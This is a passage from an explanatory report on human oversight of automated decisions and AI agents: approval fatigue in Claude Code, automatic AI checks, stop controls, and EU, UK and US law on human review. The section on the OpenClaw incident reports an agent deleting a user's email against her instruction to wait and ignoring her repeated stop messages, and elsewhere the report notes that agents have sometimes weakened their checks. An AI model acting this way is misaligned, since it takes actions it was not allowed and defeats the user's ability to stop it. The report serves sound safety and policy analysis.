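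These safeguards can fail in the same ways as a claims reviewer's override. Half of Claude Code's turns (a turn is the work it does before it next stops) last less than about 45 seconds, so a programmer who fetches a coffee may come back to a finished job. The override was unavailable for any email the agent sent while she was away. If she has switched off the approval prompts, she has also chosen to give up approving each step in advance. The override would be prohibited only if someone else, such as her employer, imposed that setting and forbade her to change it. If she leaves the prompts on but approves them by habit, the override is available and permitted but ineffective.

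### Approval by habit

Anthropic calls people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve "approval fatigue". Earlier in 2026 it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users also avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts bypassed.

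Anthropic takes the 97 per cent figure as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure could also mean that nearly all the commands were safe, so a planted test case is a better way to check whether people read before clicking.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

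An automatic check, in which another AI model judges each step before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, so requiring both approvals would have blocked only six more commands, or 943 in total.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers whose own files are at risk. Programmers at work may well catch more, but they would have to catch more than six times as many to match the automatic check. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained an action that an AI model graded as seriously harmful and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds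 of people and tasks involved.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if these reviewers read the proposed changes more carefully than the testers read their prompts.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

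People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and this rises to over 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues that a law requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The news site The Decoder instead emphasizes that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

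Part of the increase in interruptions follows from the drop in approvals. A user who sees every prompt can object by refusing one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Without prompts, she has to interrupt the agent to object. The 9 per cent is therefore not evidence that experienced users object more often overall.

Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they step in to correct the agent or add context in about 3 turns out of 100.

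People's responses to plans provide better evidence of well-aimed judgement. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual approval prompts. They seem to engage when they have an opinion about the question. But a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the figure does not show that she would notice a dangerous plan.

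Human oversight also seems to become less common as tasks get more complex. Anthropic studied agents that other companies have built on Claude and found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of actions in complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical when a task has hundreds of them.

Letting an agent act without approving each step weakens oversight mostly when its actions can't be undone. A programmer who lets the agent edit files and stops it when the tests fail may well supervise it better than a novice who approves every edit. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before releasing it. This approach is riskier with an agent that sends emails or spends money, because the action may be final before the person can react. Anthropic's experiment tested only people who were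 answering approval prompts. For a direct comparison, researchers could also plant dangerous commands in sessions with automatic approval and count how many users interrupted in time.

### The inbox that OpenClaw went on deleting

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She was running it on a Mac mini and had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

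The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was far larger. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and that OpenClaw compressed the earlier conversation when the emails filled that space. Yue said the compression lost her instruction to wait. She was not sure this was the whole explanation. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

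Willison (2026) describes Yue's screenshots of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes there.

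Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete them. The command moved messages to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some.

Yue understood the problem within a minute or two but could not stop the agent from where she was. A programmer who approves prompts by habit is able to refuse an action but does not understand what they are approving.

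Her instruction to wait was a sentence in the conversation, not an enforced permission prompt, so it worked only as long as the model had it and followed it. A prompt enforced by the surrounding program would have held the deletions for her approval even after the model lost the instruction. Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory file to get explicit approval first. Compression does not erase that file, so the rule is more likely to last, but the model still has to follow it.

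### Asking an agent to stop and cutting it off

The model seems to have received Yue's messages as more text to interpret. OpenClaw could be stopped without relying on the model's interpretation, since, as other users told her, the program already treated a plain "stop" as a command to end the run. In release notes published just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) listed "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases with the same effect.

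OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists 20 such phrases in English, including all three that Yue typed. The user has to send the phrase as its own message. By default, any other message sent during a run only guides the agent at its next step. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so the model would have to interpret it.

| What the user does | What has to respond | How it can fail |
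|---|---|---|
| Asks in ordinary words | The model | It misreads the request, disregards it or gets to it too late |
| Sends a fixed stop phrase | The program that runs the model | The user doesn't know the phrase |
| Ends the processes | The computer | The user can't reach the computer |
| Withdraws the agent's access to the account | The email provider | The user doesn't know how, or takes too long |

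If the agent has started a background process, OpenClaw's instructions are to ask the agent to end it, so stopping the process relies on the model again, as in the first row.

An ideal user who knew the phrase could have typed "stop" at 6:00 and saved the later emails. On the strict test, the override was available for those emails and unavailable for any that the agent had deleted before Yue could have noticed. Yue was like the Lion Air crew, who had working switches but did not know about the software behind them. Teaching people a list of phrases is a poor remedy, because someone watching her inbox disappear will type whatever comes to mind. As at Knight Capital, people need a stop they can use before they understand the cause. It should work from wherever they are likely to be, and the agent should be unable to interfere with it, since agents have sometimes weakened the checks on them.

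### Which steps to ask about

Developers can have an agent ask for approval before every step that changes something, or only before those that would be costly or hard to undo. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* requires the French company's agent, Work, to ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system.

OpenAI leaves more of the choice to users of Dots, its personal agents. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user decides what the agent may do on its own, reviews its work and can pause it at any time. The rule for purchases is stricter. At its launch in November 2026, OpenAI's digital wallet for Dots required the user to review the items, see the total, choose a card and approve with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The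 check applies to each purchase, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

Another OpenAI product, ChatGPT agent, requires the user to confirm high-impact actions and, in "watch mode", to supervise the agent on certain websites.

The purchase screen shows the user the facts that matter, the items and the price, when she decides whether to buy. The scan is harder to complete absent-mindedly than a click, but it proves only that the right person was there. She may still not have read the total.

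A broad approval rule takes up more of the user's attention than a narrow one, but a narrow rule requires someone to predict which actions will matter. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, so asking about those alone would produce over 99 per cent fewer prompts than asking about every action. But some reversible actions also do harm. If an agent publishes a private file, the user can take it down a minute later, but somebody may already have copied it.

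### Two dangerous steps in 200

Suppose a programmer answers 200 prompts in one long session each day, and two of them would do serious damage if she approved them. If she refuses dangerous steps at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, 17 per cent for the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent for the other 150, she stops 8 per cent of them on average. Of the twelve dangerous steps she sees in six days, she stops about one and approves about eleven.

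Suppose she stops 80 per cent of dangerous steps when she reads each prompt carefully, which takes one minute for a routine prompt and two for a complicated one. The agent could ask her to approve all 200 steps or only the ten that a rule marks as irreversible or costly.

| What the agent asks about | How she reads | Time per day | Dangerous steps stopped, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 steps | 5 seconds each | 17 minutes | 0.16 |
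| All 200 steps | 1 minute each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.6 |
| Ten steps, including both dangerous ones | 2 minutes each | 20 minutes | 1.6 |
| Ten steps, including one dangerous one | 2 minutes each | 20 minutes | 0.8 |
| Ten steps, including both dangerous ones | 5 seconds each | Under 1 minute | 0.34 |

Few people will spend over three hours a day reading prompts, so the realistic alternative to the narrow rule is the approach in the top row. Even a narrow rule that misses one of the two dangerous steps stops five times as many dangerous steps as that approach. It would have to miss nine in ten before asking about everything worked as well.

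The gain depends on how she uses the time she saves. If she clicks through the ten prompts as quickly as she did the 200, she stops only 0.34 dangerous steps a day. If the rule also overlooks one of the dangerous steps, she is back to about 0.17.

An automatic check could cover the 190 steps she no longer sees. If the rule overlooks one of the two dangerous steps and the check blocks such steps 89 per cent of the time, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, she and the check would together stop about 1.7 of the two on average.

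## What the law counts as human involvement, and who takes the blame

The law sometimes requires a person to take part when an insurer, an employer or a welfare office makes automated decisions about people. Some legal tests require only that a person was present. Others depend on whether that person could change the result, had the right training, or looked at the case, so the same insurer's claims process can pass one test and fail another.

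### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, but this usually happens after the decision has taken effect, so it is an appeal rather than an override.

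Read literally, the article stops applying as soon as anyone clicks "approve". Green points out that this gives organisations a reason to add a superficial human step. Data protection regulators have tried to prevent this. Guidance from the EU's national authorities, which he quotes, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK regulator also says that rubber-stamping is not enough.

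In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this stricter reading to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that its staff had made those decisions. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the account closures as automated decisions. In the Ola case, it required the company to explain automated decisions that used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

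The Uber ruling put the burden on the company to prove that the human involvement was real. This matters when a review may have been nominal, because the company has logs of how long anyone spent on a case and a dismissed driver can't see them.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. Without the ruling, both companies could have denied making an automated decision, SCHUFA because the bank decided and the bank because its loan officer did.

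The judgment does not specify what counts as too strongly. According to Green, some regulators' guidance suggests treating decisions as automated if people agree with the software too often. But frequent agreement is weak evidence that the decisions are automated, because even an excellent reviewer will seldom disagree with accurate software.

The UK wrote the stricter reading into law in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. However, the Act lets organisations make many more decisions automatically, provided people can contest them and obtain human intervention. A finding that human review was only nominal therefore has fewer consequences than before, although the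 stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

The EU may loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warns that the European Commission wants to move away from the article's general ban and make automated decisions easier. The other EU institutions seem less keen. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early text from the member states' governments appeared to drop the proposed change to the article's structure. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the European Parliament's draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text.

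The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament would follow. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a change.

### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly governs how providers design high-risk systems. A provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

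The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, but her crews worked side by side. Separate checks may work better if the second person doesn't know what the first concluded.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future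 of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A provider that has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2029 that was never built to meet Article 14.

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI understood it well enough. Now they must only take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still separately requires trained overseers, but from the later start date.

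Article 14 may not apply to how a private insurer handles claims. For health insurance, the list of high-risk uses covers assessing risk and setting prices but does not mention claims.

### Who may refuse care in the United States

American rules for health insurers focus on who denies care and on what basis. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) summarises the 2023 rule for Medicare Advantage. Insurers may not decide whether care is medically necessary using software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. This resembles the right that the court recognised in *Fox v. Bowen*. An insurer can still consult a prediction such as nH Predict's 17 days, but it must also consider the patient's own circumstances.

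Several states have added their own tests. These three were in force by late 2026:

- Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer may not rely solely on an "algorithmic automated process".
- Alabama requires insurers that use AI to approve or refuse treatment in advance to base the decision on the patient's medical history and clinical circumstances. The law took effect on 1 October 2026.
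- Indiana has since 1 July 2026 prohibited insurers from using AI as the sole basis for "downcoding" a claim (paying it as a cheaper service) unless a health professional reviews the patient's medical record.

The details of the Alabama and Indiana laws come from *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Alabama's insurers must also certify every year that their AI does not rely on group datasets. Taken literally, that would rule out any prediction based on similar patients, including those nH Predict makes. From 1 January 2027, Utah will require health professionals who deny care to use independent medical judgement not dictated by an AI recommendation.

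Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, has no explicit rule on automation. In June 2026 MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the programme, proposed one in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026). It recommended guidance making clear that a person with appropriate expertise must "review and authorize" every denial, including partial denials and those that software proposes. Each denial would have to rest on an individual determination of medical necessity. MACPAC also wants the government to add a similar requirement to the regulations for the part of Medicaid that states run directly, without private insurers.

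These recommendations are not binding until the government adopts them. The states and insurers that MACPAC interviewed said they already left all denials to people and used software only to approve requests. This is hard to check because federal and state authorities have little information about how insurers use automation. The outside organisations that review Medicaid insurers' quality do not have to assess whether denials are clinically appropriate.

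### Patients whom the state laws don't reach

Even a well-written state law leaves out many patients. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, generally exempts employers that fund their own health plans from state insurance rules, and most workers insured through their jobs are in such plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of their claims, but according to KFF no guidance explains what that means when an insurer uses AI. The Department of Labor's case against UMR suggests that bulk denials can violate this requirement even without AI, though UMR settled before a court ruled.

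The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws more broadly. In a December 2025 executive order, it set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. It has since recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general state laws on fraud and consumer protection. Insurers' trade groups also want a single national approach, and complain that differing state laws take time away from serving patients.

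Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, thinks a legal challenge to the executive order would probably succeed, because the power to override state laws generally belongs to Congress. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, which quotes her, notes that Congress twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined.

If Congress does act, much may depend on how a state has worded its law. A requirement that only a clinical peer may deny care applies whether software or a clerk proposed the denial, so a state could defend it as ordinary insurance regulation. Alabama would find it harder to make that argument because its rules apply only to insurers that use AI.

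### One claims desk under eight tests

The table applies each test to three versions of the hypothetical claims desk and shows whether the test would catch the failure. In the first, the denial letters leave before the reviewer starts work. In the second, the insurer forbids her to reverse a denial. In the third, she signs all 100 without opening a file. Courts have not settled most of these questions, so the answers are based on the wording of the tests. They also assume that each law applies to the desk.

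| Test | What it checks | Letters leave before she arrives (unavailable) | She may not reverse a denial (prohibited) | She signs without opening files (nominal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Any person took part | Yes | No | No |
| Article 22, as applied to Uber | Her part was more than symbolic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SCHUFA judgment | The score does not largely settle the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
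| UK Act of 2025 | Her involvement was meaningful | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | She can override and stop the system, and has the authority and training to do so | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Medicare Advantage rule and Medicaid recommendation | A professional reviewed the denial, which considered the individual | Yes | Doubtful | Only if "review" means reading the file |
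| Indiana | A professional reviewed the medical record | Yes | No | Yes |
| Utah, from 2027 | A professional used independent judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to prove |

Under every test, a decision with no reviewer lacks human involvement, although the law may still allow it under an exception. The answers about prohibited overrides assume an outright ban, so they are less certain than they appear. For example, if an insurer allows a reviewer to reverse denials but lowers her performance rating for each reversal, she has the authority that Article 26 requires, and her role in the decision is more than symbolic.

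None of these tests mentions targets, bonuses or discipline. Utah's comes closest to covering them, because a judgement made under threat of a bad appraisal is hardly independent. The families in the Lokken case obtained an order for naviHealth's appraisal records through a claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with members, not through any law on human oversight.

Indiana's test is useful against nominal review because an inspector can check whether it was met. A log can show whether the reviewer opened the medical record, and her working hours limit how many records she could have read, as at Cigna. Proving that her judgement was not independent is much harder, because a careful reviewer who agrees with the software signs the same decision as one who never looked. However, a log showing that she opened the record doesn't prove she read it, and Indiana's law covers only downcoding.

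The case is harder when the overnight program restores a denial after the reviewer has approved the claim. The claimant could argue under Article 22 that no person made the final decision. But a law that only requires a professional to review the file might be satisfied, because the reviewer did review it.

### Green's two objections

A reviewer who misses most errors can pass all of these tests. Green found the same weakness when he sorted 41 policies on government algorithms by what they require of people. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that people keep discretion, and only seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, though together they imply that the reviewer must be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all relevant information herself.

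His first objection is that people can't reliably do this. The field evidence supports him on average, but the Allegheny County screeners and a minority of the bail judges are exceptions. Lawmakers are therefore not justified in assuming either that oversight works or that it never does.

Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court can't offer the reassurance that it makes no difference.

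A judge might escape the dilemma by letting the score change some sentences and rejecting it where she knows a decisive fact it leaves out. This works if she rejects wrong scores much more often than right ones, but the court had no evidence that judges do.

Green calls his alternative "institutional oversight". A government agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win public approval. If an algorithm needs so many overrides that nobody trusts it alone, Green would have the agency improve it or stop using it.

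Private insurers don't answer to voters, so this procedure would not transfer to them directly. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes a similar proposal for them by the law professor Jennifer Oliva. States would require vendors to validate coverage algorithms before selling them and to monitor them afterwards, much as US regulators treat high-risk medical devices. Because the duty would fall on vendors rather than health plans, it might avoid the ERISA problem, though Oliva admits that courts could disagree.

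Continued monitoring would matter for human oversight too. Overrides that help at first can do harm once the software improves, so evidence that an agency or vendor collected before launch can go out of date.

### What a signature is good for

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes a narrower criticism of the state insurance laws. He told KFF Health News that most of those he had seen would require a person to sign off on the AI's decision without making clear how much review is enough. People also tend over time to approve whatever the computer suggests. Illinois's test is open to this criticism because even a highly qualified clinical peer can sign off without reviewing the decision carefully.

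Even a weak duty has some value because it makes someone responsible and creates a record. Reporters could compare one Cigna medical director's denials with her working hours only because the company attributed the denials to her. Patients could sue on the ground that no doctor had really decided, because their plans promised that one would. If Cigna had openly automated the denials, the count would not have reflected on its doctors and patients would have had no such promise to enforce.

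But the record helps only if somebody outside the company sees it. ProPublica relied on leaked documents, and the families in the Lokken case waited more than two years for a court to order the company to produce its documents. Some states now collect part of the record. Since June 2026, Maryland has required insurers to report every quarter how many denials they issued and whether they used AI, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. A 2026 law in Washington State requires insurers to report how many requests they denied with AI's help, according to Silverboard and colleagues. These totals can show a sudden change, but not whether the denials were right.

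### The moral crumple zone

A responsible person who can't prevent harm to patients may mainly serve to protect the organisation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

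In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green reports that the companies behind the system blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

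The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but that would not have made the system safe. Suppose the system produces 100 matches, of which 96 are wrong, and detectives reject 90 per cent of the wrong ones. About ten innocent people would remain under suspicion, compared with at most four correct matches. The people who chose such a tool had far more control over that result than any detective.

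In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over the Tempe crash. The operator behind the wheel was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

An attentive driver could have avoided the collision, so the operator had more control than Elish's idea supposes, and she was not convicted for failing to do the impossible. But Uber's decisions about staffing, supervision and the late alert made a lapse of attention more likely and more deadly, and no one at Uber faced criminal charges for those decisions.

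Lawmakers can reduce this risk by placing the duty on the organisation. The GDPR holds responsible whoever decides how and why to use people's data, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation using a system to choose and support a capable overseer. An insurer that gives its reviewer 4.8 minutes for a file that needs fifteen has broken the rule, even if she signs off on the decision. But such laws don't protect the reviewer from other kinds of liability. The Tempe operator was convicted under Arizona's ordinary criminal law, which would have applied to her even if a separate law had made Uber responsible for oversight.

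## How to keep human judgement working at the point of decision

A law can require an insurer to give its reviewer time and authority, but someone still has to organise her working day. Most helpful measures are cheap, except giving her enough time to read. Each measure protects a different condition for effective review, so a reviewer with an excellent display but an impossible caseload will still let errors through.

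### Holding the decision until someone has made it

The simplest measure is to keep each denial letter in a queue until the reviewer has decided the case. The effect of this delay depends on whether the patient is already receiving care. Holding a denial that would end a nursing-home stay keeps the care going, but if the patient needs permission to start treatment, holding the denial delays the treatment too. MACPAC notes that a federal rule cuts the time that Medicaid insurers have for such decisions from 14 days to seven, so they can't hold letters indefinitely.

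The insurer therefore has to choose what happens if nobody has read the file by the deadline. The safer default is the outcome whose errors are easier to correct. Here that usually means approval, because an insurer can absorb a needless payment more easily than a patient can make up a month of missed treatment. If the reviewer is off sick and all 100 denials lapse, the insurer makes 90 payments it did not owe. That cost is real, but it falls on the organisation that decides how many reviewers to hire, whereas a default of denial would leave patients to bear the harm from understaffing.

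Some health plans already apply part of this idea by letting software approve requests but not refuse them. MACPAC notes that vendors report a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases, so patients whose requests the software approves don't wait for a reviewer.

Later steps must also leave the reviewer's decision intact. The payment program should use her decision, not the original score, and any program that needs to change the result should send the case back to her. A nightly comparison of her decisions with the letters sent out would show by the next morning whether a denial she had overturned had been reinstated.

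Managers who want to apply a correction to every case can do so before the reviewer sees each one. If Zillow had added its 7 per cent first, the analyst would have seen a price of $428,000 for the house beside the motorway and could still have reduced it to $380,000. However, staff may then undo part of a change that managers wanted everywhere.

A stop control needs to be tested in practice. Someone can use it on a quiet afternoon, without warning the technicians, and time how long the system takes to stop. If Knight Capital's router had traded at a steady pace, stopping it after five minutes instead of 45 would have prevented roughly eight-ninths of its trades. A test interrupts the service for a while, but this is worthwhile if it reveals that the control doesn't work.

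### Making disagreement safe

Agreement with the software should not count for or against a reviewer in her appraisal. Rewarding agreement produces the pressure that naviHealth's former case managers described, while rewarding disagreement encourages her to override at random. Her manager can instead assess her on cases where the right answer is known. This is slower and more expensive than counting overrides, because someone has to establish the right answers.

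Overriding a recommendation should also take no more work than accepting it. The software could draft both an approval letter and a denial letter, or neither, to avoid the "click and close" denials that former Cigna doctors described.

Requiring a reviewer to name a checkable fact makes overrides a little more work, but she will make fewer bad ones. The insurer can keep this benefit by asking for one fact whether she upholds a denial or overrides it. For example, "the last infusion was on 3 May" can support a denial, and "the infusions continue until 19 May" can support an override. If each note takes a minute, 100 files take an extra hour and 40 minutes.

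A reviewer overrides in good faith if she has read the file and recorded a reason she believes. If she is wrong, her manager should look for a fault in her training or the display before considering discipline. This makes it harder to deal with a careless reviewer, so the manager needs evidence from more than one case.

Guilt, like fear of punishment, can discourage people from intervening, and a rule against retaliation can't remove that guilt. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, one participant looked for answers to which the AI had given too many points and felt guilty about the students whose marks would fall. Another looked for students whom the AI might fail unjustly and had a better experience.

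Most of the evidence for these measures comes from workplaces that seem to have lacked them. The accounts from naviHealth and Cigna make it plausible that removing the pressure would help, but don't show by how much.

### Caseloads in minutes

An insurer can set caseloads in advance with the same calculation used to test the workload at Cigna. It should not estimate how long a proper review takes from its existing averages, because averages from rushed reviews will be too short. It could instead give careful reviewers files containing known errors, set no target, and find the point at which extra minutes no longer help them catch more errors.

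A daily limit based only on the average review time leaves no room for files that take longer. If a review takes 15 minutes on average, 24 files fill a reviewer's six hours of reading time, and on about half of all days she will have to hurry or stay late. If the times vary independently with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, a limit of 20 files reduces that to about one day in 20.

A limit of twenty files a day needs a rule for any files beyond it. An extra file can go to a colleague or wait until the next day, and if nobody has read it by the deadline, the safer default applies. Without such a rule, the reviewer will sign the extra files despite the limit.

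### Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's

A reviewer who forms her own view before seeing the software's can compare the two. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors use other kinds, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 people recruited online. The participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

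| Condition | Questions where the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on questions where the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so 19 more correct answers per 100 of those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. The smaller rise implies that participants did about 5 points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67 per cent correct, compared with 72). They caught more errors but also rejected more good advice. For an insurer, this is worthwhile only if missing a wrong denial does more harm than overturning a correct one.

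The three versions did not differ significantly, although the study may have been too small to detect a difference. They do take different amounts of time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 files adds 50 minutes, while clicking a button takes almost no time. Recording an answer first takes longer than clicking, but it creates a log that reviewers can check for automation bias.

Participants tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they used a design they liked less and trusted less. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload people and make their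 work worse.

The participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work on an unfamiliar task, so professionals may respond differently. In the mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane, radiologists who made their own assessments first still often abandoned correct assessments, which gives some reason for caution.

If an insurer's claims reviewer sees only the claims that the software proposes to deny, she knows its recommendation before she opens a file. The insurer can mix in some claims that the software would have approved, and hide the software's reason until she has recorded her view.

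### Choosing what the reviewer sees

A display can list the information the software did not use. For a patient in a nursing home, it might show that the software used the diagnosis and age but not yesterday's nursing note. The reviewer then knows where to look for a fact that might change the answer. The list should cover only documents in the file and facts that often matter, such as who is at home to help, because a complete list would be endless. The support for this is indirect. The Allegheny County screeners, who noticed many wrong risk scores, could consult the original records as well as the score.

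The software can also send reviewers only the cases where its output is least certain. If the 30 least certain of 100 proposed denials contain 7 of the 10 wrong ones, errors make up 23 per cent of the reviewer's pile instead of 10 per cent. By the accuracy formula, she then breaks even if she overrides wrong outputs at 3.3 times the rate of right ones, instead of nine times. She can also spend more than three times as long on each file in the same total time.

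But the other 70 files still contain three wrong denials for which the software reported low uncertainty. If nobody reads those files, the three patients lose the protection of review. Some legal rules also require a person to review every denial. Uncertainty is therefore better used to decide which files get extra time or a second reader than to decide which ones to skip.

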